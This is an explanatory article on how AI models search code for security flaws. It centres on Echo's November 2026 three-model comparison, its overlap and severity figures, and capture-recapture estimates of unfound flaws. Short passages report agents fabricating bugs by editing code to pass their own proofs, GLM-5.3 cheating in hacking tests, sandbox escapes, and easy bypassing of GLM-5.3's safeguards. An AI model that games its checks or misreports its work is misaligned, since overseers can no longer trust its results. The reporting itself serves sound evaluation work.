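# How far AI models agree on security flaws: the Echo comparison of November 2026 and related tests

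## How AI models search code for security flaws

Automated vulnerability discovery uses software to look for security flaws in other software. In 2026 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, became good enough at this that big companies now run them across their own code. Different models can report different flaws in the same code. In November 2026 the security company Echo ran three models on three projects, and only one of 121 distinct potential issues was found by all three, according to *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026). The meaning of such a figure depends on what counts as a flaw and how the lists are compared.

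### Vulnerabilities and shared code

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what its owner meant to prevent, such as reading other people's data or crashing a service. For example, a website might accept photos from visitors, where each photo file starts with a number giving the length of its caption. The program sets aside 100 bytes of memory for the caption, then copies in that many bytes from the file, whatever the number is. This works for ordinary photos, but if an attacker uploads a file in which the number is 5,000, the extra 4,900 bytes overwrite whatever is next to that space in memory. The site may just crash, but if the attacker chose the bytes carefully, the machine may run the attacker's instructions. Adding one line of code that rejects captions over 100 bytes fixes the mistake.

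Few website developers write their own code for reading photos. Most use a library, a ready-made component that is usually open source, meaning anybody may read and reuse it. A flaw in a popular library is therefore a flaw in every program that includes it. One of Echo's three targets came from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, and has more than 350 million downloads a month, according to Mitchell. Echo's researcher Yuval Saggie told Smith that the company wanted "popular libraries whose whole job is to read data from strangers" (*Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, 2026). A library's maintainers, the people responsible for it, receive the reports of flaws and accept the fixes. Many are volunteers, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* points out. Because the code is public, attackers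 can search it just as maintainers can.

### A search, step by step

A language model takes in text and produces text. Everything else in a search comes from the harness, the software around the model that gives it code, tools and instructions and collects its findings. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple harness that the AI company Anthropic uses to test its models. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (Cloudflare, 2026) describes a more elaborate one that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses to scan well over a hundred of its own code repositories. A run is one complete search of a target by one model.

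The first step is to decide where to look. Anthropic's harness puts the program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and has the model rank every file from 1 to 5. Files that only define constants get a 1, and files that parse raw data from the internet or handle logins get a 5. Separate copies of the model then take one file each, starting with the highest-ranked. At Cloudflare, a group of agents (copies of the model working with tools) first maps the software, and the work is then divided by type of attack. Cloudflare says it splits up the job because, about an hour into a single long session, the model's working memory filled up and it lost track of flaws it had already found.

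Next the model reads the code and looks for a possible flaw. In the photo program, it might notice that the copying step uses a number from the file without first comparing it with 100. It can then run the program and add debugging code to test whether the flaw is real. Cloudflare saw quality improve most when it gave the agents a sandbox, an isolated space where they could compile pieces of the code and try to crash them.

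A suspicious line is harmless if no attacker can reach it, for example because an earlier function already rejects long captions. So the model, or a separate agent, traces the path from outside input to the faulty code. This can be the hardest part, as a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD shows. Carlini and colleagues recount how Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found code that would crash the machine only if a number in an incoming network message were both below one limit and above another, which is impossible for ordinary numbers. But OpenBSD compared such numbers by subtracting them, which gives wrong answers when they are about two billion apart. A missing check elsewhere let an attacker send a number that far away, so both comparisons came out true and anyone able to connect to the machine could crash it.

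A search can fail at any of these steps. Smith describes a flaw in Echo's npm package that lets 512 bytes of bad input bring down a service that uses the package to add files to an archive. Of the three models, only Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 reported the flaw. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, never opened that part of the code, according to Saggie, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the right lines but was looking for another kind of attack.

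The model returns a finding, which is a written claim that a particular piece of code contains a security flaw. The claim may be wrong. Cloudflare requires the model to name the attacker and the boundary that the attack crosses before it can file a finding. This rule screens out empty claims, such as the claim that a person with permission to write to a database can write to it.

Several findings often describe the same flaw, so the harness merges them into one distinct finding. Cloudflare found that comparing file names or wording was not enough to identify duplicates, so it assigned agents to group reports by their underlying cause, asking whether a single fix would close several at once. Some duplicates are still missed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) records that the company lowered some of its published totals in November 2026 after discovering that many findings it had reported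 duplicated others of its own. Missed duplicates inflate the total, and in a comparison of models they also hide agreement. If two models report the same flaw and nobody merges the reports, it is counted as two flaws, each found by only one model.

The last step is validation, which separates real flaws from false or harmless findings. Anthropic's harness passes each report to a fresh copy of the model and asks whether the bug is "real and interesting", which discards some real flaws as too minor to matter. Cloudflare uses a different model to judge the findings, on the theory that a model grading its own work will approve all of it. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks saw about 30% false positives across its products, though the rate fell as the company taught the model about the environment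 it was searching. A confirmed vulnerability is a finding that a test or an expert review has shown to be real.

### Proof, severity and disclosure

The most persuasive evidence for a finding is a proof of concept, a small program or input that shows the flaw can be triggered. For the photo site, it would be a file with 5,000 in the caption field. Memory errors like this one are easy to verify because a tool such as AddressSanitizer stops a program when it touches memory it should not. Carlini and colleagues write that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced 112 reports of this kind about the Firefox browser, and all of them were real. A faulty permission check causes no crash, so someone has to decide what the program should have allowed. Cloudflare caught agents editing the source code to make their attack work and then reporting the bug they had created, so it now runs every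 proof against an untouched copy of the code.

Severity is a rating of how much harm a flaw could do, from Low through Medium and High to Critical. One flaw can have several ratings. Anthropic records those given by its model, by the outside security firm that reviewed the finding, and by the software's maintainer. The model's rating is best read as a first guess. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported that experts had given exactly the model's rating in 89% of 198 reviewed reports, but agreement was lower in a larger sample the next month. That sample appeared in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's effort to secure critical software. Of 1,752 findings that the model had rated High or Critical, reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as High or Critical. They therefore rated nearly a third of the real flaws below High, even though this test was looser than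 April's, since a drop from Critical to High did not count as a disagreement.

Once a flaw is ready for public record, it may receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier in a shared catalogue. For example, CVE-2026-5194 is a flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices. It let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise a bank's website. Many flaws never receive one of these identifiers because some maintainers ship a fix without publishing a notice, so CVE counts understate what people and models have found.

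Someone who finds a security flaw normally tells the maintainer in private before making it public. Anthropic describes an industry convention of publishing details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if one arrives sooner, to give users time to update. Mitchell writes that this is why Echo has not named its three projects. Outsiders cannot check such results in the meantime. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash of each report, a short fingerprint computed from the text. Once the report comes out, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the company has not changed the text since publishing the hash.

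### Measuring agreement between lists

The overlap between two searches is the set of flaws that both found. Say model A lists 10 flaws, model B lists 8, and 3 are on both lists. Together the models found 10 + 8 − 3 = 15 different flaws, subtracting 3 because the shared flaws would otherwise be counted twice. The Jaccard index is the number of flaws that both searches found divided by the number that at least one found, here 3/15 = 0.2. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. Lists of very different lengths cannot score high. If one model reports 100 flaws and another reports only 10 of those 100, the index is 0.1.

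News reports more often give the share of flaws that only one model found. For A and B it is 12 of 15, or 80%. Suppose a third model, C, finds 9 flaws: 5 new ones, 2 that only A had found, 1 that only B had found and 1 that both had found. The combined list grows to 20. Only one model found 14 of these (5 from A, 4 from B, 5 from C), so the share drops to 70%. The share that every model found also drops, from 3 in 15 to 1 in 20. A's and B's findings are the same as before, and the Jaccard index between them is still 0.2.

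A simple model makes the effect general. Let each of *n* models find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the others. Among the flaws that at least one model finds, the expected share with exactly one finder is then about *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) / (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*), and the share that all of them find is about *p*^*n* / (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*). With *p* at 0.3:

| Models taking part | Found by only one | Found by all | Jaccard index of any two |
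|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 18% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 67% | 4% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 12% | under 0.001% | 0.18 |

Real models do not fit this pattern exactly, partly because some flaws are easier to find than others. But the share of flaws that every model finds can never rise when another model is added. The share that only one model finds usually falls, though it can rise if almost all the flaws the added model finds are new. Percentages from a test of three models are therefore not comparable with those from a test of ten. Jaccard indices for pairs of models are easier to compare across tests, provided the models' lists of flaws are of similar length.

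### From Mythos Preview to the end of 2026

Models were already finding many flaws before April 2026. In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. It could rarely build an exploit, a working attack that uses a flaw. Epoch AI, a research group, treats finding and exploiting flaws as separate abilities, and an attacker needs both. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was far better at exploiting flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that, when given flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

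Anthropic held the model back from general release. It launched Project Glasswing the same day, giving access to partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation and to more than 40 other organisations, with up to $100 million in usage credits. The aim was to let defenders repair important software before similar abilities spread, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they or the model rated High or Critical, and that in June about 150 more organisations were due to join. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large software organisations and found that June's total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the launch announcement. Better tools probably explain much of the increase, but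 the large number of people who had started looking may too.

Mythos Preview's head start was short. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, as Axios reported in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In June, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. Its successor, GLM-5.3, came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own exploit tests, and its safeguards were easy to bypass, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (2026).

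Access to the closed models also widened. Since 6 October, qualifying security professionals have been able to apply for Mythos 5.1 through three tiers of Anthropic's verification programme. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, and far more candidates were still waiting for review (Anthropic, 2026).

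## Echo's comparison of three models

Echo sells secured versions of open-source software to businesses. According to CTech, its founders, Eilon Elhadad and Eylam Milner, had an earlier company, Argon, which Aqua Security bought. Echo announced its comparison on 18 November 2026 in a press release, which IT Business Net published as *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026). No technical paper came with the release, so outsiders know the method only from the release and from what Echo has told journalists.

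### The models and who can use them

Of the three models that Echo compared, Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol are closed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Anthropic and OpenAI both make organisations register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. To use Mythos 5.1, an organisation must pass Anthropic's verification programme. Echo used GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted security teams. A company can belong to both makers' programmes. *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (Guillardoy and Nickels, 2026) describes how Okta, which makes login software, scanned millions of lines of code with earlier models it got through Daybreak and Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

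Anyone can download GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights, the files needed to run the model, for two weeks while it strengthened the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change the model almost without restriction. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that simple tricks got past the safety controls in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

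Neither closed model was its maker's newest when Echo published. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* that a test of AI-written code already included GPT-6 by 30 October. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2, which was better at finding vulnerabilities, by 10 November. Newer models could agree more if each finds more of the same flaws, or less if each gets better at finding flaws the others miss.

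### One run per model per project

Two of the three projects are Maven libraries, which are components for Java programs, and the third is the npm package. Mitchell reports that more than 24,000 GitHub users have starred one of the Maven libraries and that the other has more than 80,000 lines of code. All three projects are actively maintained, and researchers have been looking for flaws in them for years. The models therefore had to look for flaws that people had missed, which is harder than searching new code.

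Echo gave every model the same version of the code and the same harness, and put all the findings through the same validation. This rules out some obvious explanations for different results, such as one model having better tools. But a shared harness can still favor the way one model works. For example, if its instructions are vague about where to look, a model that explores widely by default has an advantage that it would lose under a stricter plan.

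According to Smith, each model searched each project once, for nine runs in all. A model can report different flaws when it searches the same code again, so a gap between two single runs reflects both chance and the difference between the models. PentesterLab (2026) considered this variation the most useful result of a test in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each. The variation also weakens Echo's statement that no model led in every project. GPT-5.6 Sol led on one of the three projects, and a second set of runs might have changed that.

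### From 446 findings to 121

The nine runs produced 446 findings. According to Mitchell, Echo then removed repeated reports, problems that an attacker could not reach, behaviour that the project documents, and false positives. That left 121 distinct findings, of which 100 came from only one model, 20 from two models, and one from all three.

The 121 findings account for at least 143 of the original 446 reports (100 + 2 × 20 + 3), because a finding shared by two models begins as at least two reports. The other 303 or fewer include both rejected claims and cases where one model reported the same flaw more than once. The published totals do not separate the two, so they don't show how many claims were rejected.

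All three models separately flagged the same eight potential issues before the filtering, and seven of these did not survive it. A team that acted only on unanimous findings would have kept those seven and thrown away 120 that Echo kept.

Eight cases are too few to show that shared findings are worse than others. If each finding had a 27% chance of surviving filtering (121 of 446 issues did), one or none of eight would survive about a third of the time. The real survival rate is higher than 27% because the 446 include repeats, which makes the result a little more surprising. Still, agreement between the models did not prove that a finding was valid.

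A plausible reason is that the models use similar cues to judge what is dangerous. Any model or human reviewer will notice a function that runs commands it reads from a file. In a library that people have studied for years, someone has usually already fixed such a function or warned about it in the manual, so all three models can report it and be wrong for the same reason.

The filter accounts for little of the disagreement. If Echo had kept all seven, the three models would still have agreed on only 8 of 128 findings. Duplicates that Echo failed to merge could matter more, because they hide agreement.

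### How a model misses a flaw

A flaw may be missing from a model's list because the model never saw the code, or because it read the code and drew a different conclusion. Echo's examples include both cases.

Only Mythos 5.1 reported the archive flaw in the npm package. Almost everywhere in the package, a certain kind of bad input produces only a warning. In one place it instead produces an error that bypasses the application's error handling. The package runs on Node.js, software for running JavaScript on servers, where a single process often serves many users, so an error that kills the process can cut them all off at once.

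GLM-5.3 missed the flaw because it never opened that code, and how often this happens depends partly on the harness. Anthropic's harness runs a separate copy of the model for each file, so it would miss a file only if the search stopped before reaching it. If a harness lets the model choose where to look, whether it opens a given file depends more on chance. Having the model read every file, or running it again, could fix this kind of miss.

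GPT-5.6 Sol read the right lines but checked them for another kind of attack, so opening more files would not have helped. It might work better to divide the work by type of attack, as Cloudflare does, so that one agent checks only whether bad input can crash the program. The flaw is also hard to see without comparing those lines with the rest of the library, which handles the same input safely.

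The third way to miss a flaw is to find it but not classify it as a flaw. GLM-5.3 rated another issue in the npm package Critical and Mythos 5.1 rated it High, while GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed it as documented behaviour. Echo tested the issue and rated it Low. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer was arguably the best of the three, since Low is closer to harmless than to Critical.

Experts disagree about such cases too. Suppose the manual of a photo library tells developers to check the length of captions themselves. A website that skips this check is open to attack. One reviewer will blame the website, while another will blame the library for making the mistake so easy. A model that blames the website will leave the issue off its list, even though it understood the code.

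A count of overlap doesn't distinguish between these kinds of miss. Echo has given examples of each but no totals, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 100 single-model findings were in code that the other models never opened. The kind of miss matters when planning a search, because a model that skipped a file by chance may well open it next time, but one that classed a behaviour as acceptable will probably do so again.

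### How serious the flaws were

The models rated 55 of the 121 findings (45%) High or Critical. Echo then tried to exploit all 55 using automated proof-of-concept testing. Saggie told Smith that only 31 kept the High or Critical label.

| Result | Findings | Share of the 55 | Share of all 121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked, confirmed at High | 31 | 56% | 26% |
| Worked, but did far less harm than the model claimed | 11 | 20% | 9% |
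| Did not work | 13 | 24% | 11% |
| Rated Medium or Low by the models | 66 | – | 55% |

In its release, Echo says that only 26% of the findings held up at High or Critical. Saggie told Smith that 56% is the fairer measure. Both percentages describe the same 31 findings, which are 26% of all 121 findings and 56% of the 55 that the models had called severe.

Of the 55 severe warnings, 42 (76%) described flaws that worked when Echo tried them, although 11 of those were much less harmful than the model had claimed. A reader could misread the 26% as meaning that three out of four severe warnings were false, because the release gives it straight after the 45%, under the heading "Most AI-generated findings didn't hold up". The 56% is the relevant figure for deciding how far to trust a model's "Critical" rating. The 26% is useful for estimating how much of a filtered list needs urgent attention.

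The figure of 31 may be too low even as a count of serious flaws, because Echo describes exploit testing only for the 55 findings with severe ratings. A serious flaw that the models had rated Medium would not be included. The 121 findings are therefore best described as potential issues, of which testing confirmed 42. Echo has not published how many of those 42 were found by more than one model, which would be a better measure of agreement on real flaws than the 1 in 121.

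Anthropic's figures from Project Glasswing show a similar tendency to overrate flaws. Human reviewers kept the rating of High or Critical for 62% of the findings that the model had rated that way, compared with 56% in Echo's test. But they rejected only 9% as not real, while 24% failed in Echo's test. The projects, models and methods were different, and a reviewer can accept a flaw without building an attack.

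Flaws in libraries are especially hard to rate because the harm depends on the program that uses the library. A crash is serious in a public website that accepts files from strangers, but trivial in a tool that a developer runs on their own files. A model given only the library has to assume one of these uses, and assuming the worst case produces the highest rating.

### What the runs cost

Echo puts the cost of the search at about $303 for Mythos 5.1, $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3. If these are totals for all three projects, the three models together cost about $355, or about $11 for each flaw that testing confirmed at High severity. These figures don't include the cost of checking the findings.

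Mythos 5.1, the expensive model, had the most validated findings overall, but GLM-5.3 found validated issues that neither of the other models reported. Echo has not released a count for each model, so readers can't compare them by cost per validated finding.

Echo gave each model the same number of runs but spent very different amounts on them. For the price of the Mythos 5.1 runs, it could have run the whole search ten times with GPT-5.6 Sol or thirteen times with GLM-5.3. To compare one expensive search with ten cheap ones, a buyer with a fixed budget would need to know how many new flaws each repeat finds.

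### GLM-5.3 as the grader

GLM-5.3 wrote the proofs of concept that Echo used to test all three models' findings, including GLM-5.3's own. When Smith asked about this, Saggie replied that one model had graded all three. Using a single grader helps hold the findings to the same standard. If each model had tested its own findings, one that wrote lenient tests could have come out ahead.

GLM-5.3 was an odd choice for the job, because Echo calls it the least reliable of the three models at judging what an attacker could exploit. Running the proof partly compensates for this, since whether the program crashes doesn't depend on the model's judgment. A working proof is therefore better evidence than the model's opinion, though a proof may fail only because GLM-5.3 wasn't good enough to write a working one.

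The closest public measure of this skill is ExploitBench. According to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the benchmark gives a model a known flaw and tests whether it can build a complete attack. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. In Z.ai's comparison, GLM-5.3 scored below Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models whose findings GLM-5.3 graded for Echo. Z.ai also says that GLM-5.3 is better at finding and verifying flaws than at exploiting them in depth. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

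Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on 100 randomly chosen tasks from its own benchmark. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, it reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. If each model tried each task once, GLM-5.3 succeeded four times and Mythos Preview six, a difference too small to rank them. The result puts GLM-5.3 near the best model of April 2026, but Echo asked it to grade the work of a later model.

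Some of the 13 findings that "did not work" could therefore be real flaws that a stronger model would have exploited, and some of the 11 downgraded ones could be more serious than they appeared. These errors would probably disadvantage Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol most, if their findings included flaws that GLM-5.3 could not fully understand. Mythos 5.1 still had the most validated findings, so any bias in favour of GLM-5.3's own findings was not strong enough to put that model first.

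The opposite error is a proof that seems to work but doesn't demonstrate the flaw. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had reached some correct answers by cheating in tests of its hacking skills. Running each proof against an untouched copy of the code, as Cloudflare does, at least stops a model from editing the code to make its attack work. The maintainers' response to the 31 confirmed flaws will be a further check.

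Problems with the grader affect the severity results much more than the overlap. Echo counted how many models had reported each of the 121 findings left after filtering, and that total includes the 13 that later failed. A better grader would have changed the 31, the 11 and the 13, but not the split of 100, 20 and 1.

### Unnamed projects and a product to sell

Until Echo names the three projects, nobody else can repeat the search, check whether two findings were the same flaw, or ask the maintainers whether they agree with the ratings. If Echo follows the usual 90-day disclosure convention, details of the flaws it found by 18 November could appear by mid-February 2027.

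The company also has a commercial interest in the result. On 14 October, five weeks before the release, it launched Echo Frontier, which runs several frontier models to look for unknown vulnerabilities (Echo, 2026). Its product page, *Clean, attack-resistant OSS libraries*, offers secured packages for JavaScript and Java, the two ecosystems in the study. The study's main conclusions, that one model is not enough and that somebody must check what the models report, are also reasons to buy these products.

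This may have influenced which numbers Echo chose to emphasise, though it does not make them false. The headline figure is the single finding, out of 121, that all three models shared, although 21 findings (17%) were shared by at least two. The release gives the 26% figure but omits the 56%, which makes the models look less accurate and checking look more necessary. Saggie did explain the difference when Smith interviewed him.

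Saggie does not claim that the exact numbers would hold for other languages or other kinds of software, but he expects two conclusions to carry over. The first is that well-maintained, trusted libraries still contain serious flaws, and the second is that another model will very likely find some that the first model missed. The 31 confirmed flaws support the first conclusion, provided that the proofs are sound. The second is consistent with Cloudflare's own scans, in which different models pointed at the same target "each turn up a different share of the bugs", though Cloudflare gives no figures. Echo ran each model only once, so its data cannot show whether using a second model finds more new flaws than running the first model again.

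## What can be calculated from the overlap

When two people proofread a page separately, the more their lists of errors overlap, the fewer errors they have probably missed. Biologists use this principle to count wild animals, and software engineers have used it since the 1970s to estimate how many defects nobody has found. The simplest version of the calculation gives a total of about 288 flaws for Echo's results, of which all three models missed about 167. But the results also fit a total of 121, which would mean the models together found every flaw.

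### Capture-recapture

The method is called capture-recapture. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* notes that Dan Geer applied it to software vulnerabilities a decade ago, and explains it with frogs. A biologist catches 41 frogs in a pond, marks them and lets them go. A week later she catches 62 frogs, and 6 of them have marks. If marked frogs are as easy to catch as the others, about 6 in every 62 frogs in the pond have marks. There are 41 marked frogs, so the pond holds about 41 × 62 / 6, or 424 frogs.

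When this method is applied to software, flaws take the place of animals and each search counts as a catch. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues trace the idea to Mills in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001). In 1972, Mills proposed planting known defects in a program and counting how many the testers found, but planted defects tended to be easier to find than real ones. In 1973, Basin instead used two testers and treated the defects found by the first as the marked animals.

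Briand and colleagues tested the method on documents whose defects they already knew. Six to eight NASA professionals had each read a document containing 15 to 29 defects, and the researchers combined their lists into every possible team of a given size. Most estimates were too low, and with fewer than four inspectors, no formula was accurate enough to be useful. For teams of three, the number of searchers in Echo, one of the steadier formulas was typically 27% too low, while another was closer on average but sometimes far too high.

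The frog formula also assumes that every animal is equally easy to catch. Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, dropped this assumption. Animals caught only once or twice are the most similar to those never caught, so her formula relies on them:

estimated total = *S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Here *S* is the number of different animals caught, *f*₁ is the number caught exactly once and *f*₂ the number caught exactly twice. In one experiment, biologists put 135 rabbits in a pen and set traps for 18 nights. They caught 76 rabbits, 43 of them once and 16 twice, so the formula gives 76 + 43² / 32, or about 134. Two older methods, which assume every rabbit is equally likely to be caught, gave 96 and 97.

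The formula is less accurate with fewer catches. Another researcher had sampled Edinburgh's 420 taxis five times under each of several schemes, and Chao's estimates from the 14 data sets ranged from 253 to 691. Chao recommends at least five samples.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) extended the approach to fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. It treated each input as a catch and each path the input took through the program as a species. In tests on six open-source programs, the estimates generally improved as inputs accumulated, but early estimates could be badly wrong, partly because a fuzzer changes where it looks based on what it has already found. AI models do this too, and Echo has only three searches per project, compared with a fuzzer's millions of inputs.

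### A calculation for Echo's findings

Echo has not published an estimate of how many flaws the models missed, so the calculation here is only an illustration. Suppose the three projects contain *N* flaws that a search of this kind could find, and each model has the same chance *p* of finding any one of them, whatever the other models find. The expected numbers are then:

- found by exactly one model: 3*Np*(1 − *p*)²
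- found by exactly two: 3*Np*²(1 − *p*)
- found by all three: *Np*³

Dividing the second line by the first gives *p* / (1 − *p*). In Echo's results this ratio is 20/100, or 0.2, so *p* is 1/6. Putting 1/6 into the first line gives 100 = 3*N* × 1/6 × 25/36, so *N* is 288.

| Found by | Expected if *N* = 288 and *p* = 1/6 | Echo's count |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 167 | unknown |
| One model | 100 | 100 |
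| Two models | 20 | 20 |
| All three models | 1.3 | 1 |

The rows for one and two models match because the calculation started from them. Only the last row tests the calculation, and the test is weak because zero, two or three shared flaws would also have been unsurprising.

Under these assumptions each model finds about 48 flaws, and any two models share about 8, for a Jaccard index of 0.09. Three runs of a single model would give the same split if each run found a random sixth of the flaws, so the split doesn't require the models to have different strengths. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, calls this "sparse sampling", meaning that searchers who each cover a small part of a large space will rarely find the same flaws.

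A rate as low as one in six, or about 17%, is plausible because models have scored both below and above it in another test. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* measured how many known flaws of one type each model found. These were missing checks that let a user open somebody else's records, for example by changing an account number in a web address. Mythos found 13.9% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol found 24.7%. The flaws in Echo's libraries are of other kinds, so these results can't confirm the rate for them.

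Rates may be low partly because models stop too soon. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) gave older models files containing different numbers of flaws. Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws in C files with one flaw, but only 39% in files with nine. The models typically reported three or four of the nine flaws. A harness that keeps sending the model back to the code should reduce this problem.

The calculation also predicts that a fourth search, as good as the first three and independent of them, would find about 48 flaws, 28 of them new.

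### The same split with nothing left to find

Now suppose the projects contain only 121 flaws, about 40 of each of three types. Each model specialises in one type. It finds every flaw of that type and has a 1 in 11 chance of finding any other flaw.

The specialist for each flaw then always finds it, so the three models together miss none. The other two models both miss a given flaw with probability (10/11)², or 100/121. Exactly one of them finds it with probability 20/121, and both do with probability 1/121. The expected split is therefore 100 flaws found by one model, 20 by two and 1 by all three, which is exactly what Echo reported.

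These two explanations have opposite consequences for someone deciding whether to keep searching, but Echo's figures fit both. Even the length of each model's list and the overlap between each pair would be about the same. To tell them apart, Echo would have to run a model again:

| Expected number of flaws | Each run finds a random sixth of 288 | Each model specialises, 121 in total |
|---|---|---|
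| On one model's list | 48 | 48 |
| Shared by two different models | 8 | 8 |
| Shared by two runs of the same model | 8 | 41 |
| New in a fourth run | 28 | 0 |

The truth is probably somewhere between identical models and perfect specialists, which are equally unrealistic. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports a Jaccard index of 0.35 to 0.83 between two runs of the same model on another codebase, so a model may well agree with itself much more than Echo's models agreed with each other. That would be evidence of some specialisation.

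Standard capture-recapture formulas work poorly when inspectors specialize. Briand and colleagues compared models in which inspectors differ in skill, defects differ in difficulty, or both. All of these models assume that a better inspector is better at finding every defect. When inspectors concentrate on different types of defect, they share fewer finds, and the formulas then give a high estimate of undetected defects.

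### Unequal models, uneven flaws and pooled projects

The estimate of 288 assumes that the three models are equally good, but other tests suggest they are not. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven models searched the same 12 targets, and each found between 4 and 116 different bugs. In Echo's test, Mythos 5.1 had the most validated findings.

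The estimate is lower if some models find more flaws than others. Suppose one model found about 86 of the flaws and the others about 29 each. The same 100 flaws found by one model and 20 found by two would then imply about 246 flaws in total and 125 unseen, instead of the 288 and 167 implied if the models were equally strong. The strong model would account for most of the flaws found by only one model, so those would be weaker evidence that many flaws remain unseen.

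Differences between flaws have the opposite effect. If some flaws are easy for every model and others hard for every model, the models will tend to find the easy ones, and their overlap will make the pool look smaller than it is. For example, 1,000 very hard flaws, each with a 1% chance of being found by any given model, would add only about 29 singles and almost no doubles. A pool of these and about 176 easier flaws, nearly 1,200 in total, would produce Echo's 100 singles and 20 doubles, with about two flaws found by all three models.

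This is why Chao calls her estimate a lower bound. Her original formula gives 371 for Echo's counts, but it assumes many samples and overstates the number of unseen flaws when there are only three. Multiplying that number by 2/3 corrects for this and gives a total of 288 again. If the models are equally good and independent but the flaws vary in difficulty, 288 is a lower bound.

Echo's totals also combine three projects, which can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose two projects have 100 flaws each. Model A finds 40 in the first and 10 in the second, while model B finds 10 and 40. By chance, they would share 4 flaws in each project. The frog formula gives the right answer for each project separately, 40 × 10 / 4 = 100. When the lists are pooled, each model has 50 flaws and they share 8, so the formula gives 312 instead of 200. If both models had found 40 in the first project and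 10 in the second, they would have shared 17 flaws and the pooled estimate would have been 147. GPT-5.6 Sol led on one of Echo's projects but not overall, so pooling is likely to have caused some overestimation.

Echo avoided one common problem by giving every model the same version of the code. Basic capture-recapture needs a closed population, in which no animals arrive or leave between catches. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares a fuzzer with a tool that uses a language model, both of which Google regularly runs on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, 25% of the vulnerabilities they reported overlapped, but the overlap was about 60% in dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. Groß notes that comparing reports tends to understate overlap. A likely reason is that developers fix a bug once one tool has reported it, so the other can no longer find it.

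### False findings

Models can report flaws that do not exist, a problem biologists rarely have when counting animals. Briand and colleagues knew every defect in their documents, so false reports could not affect their estimates. In Echo's test, 13 of the 55 severe findings did not work, and some of the other 66 findings may also be false.

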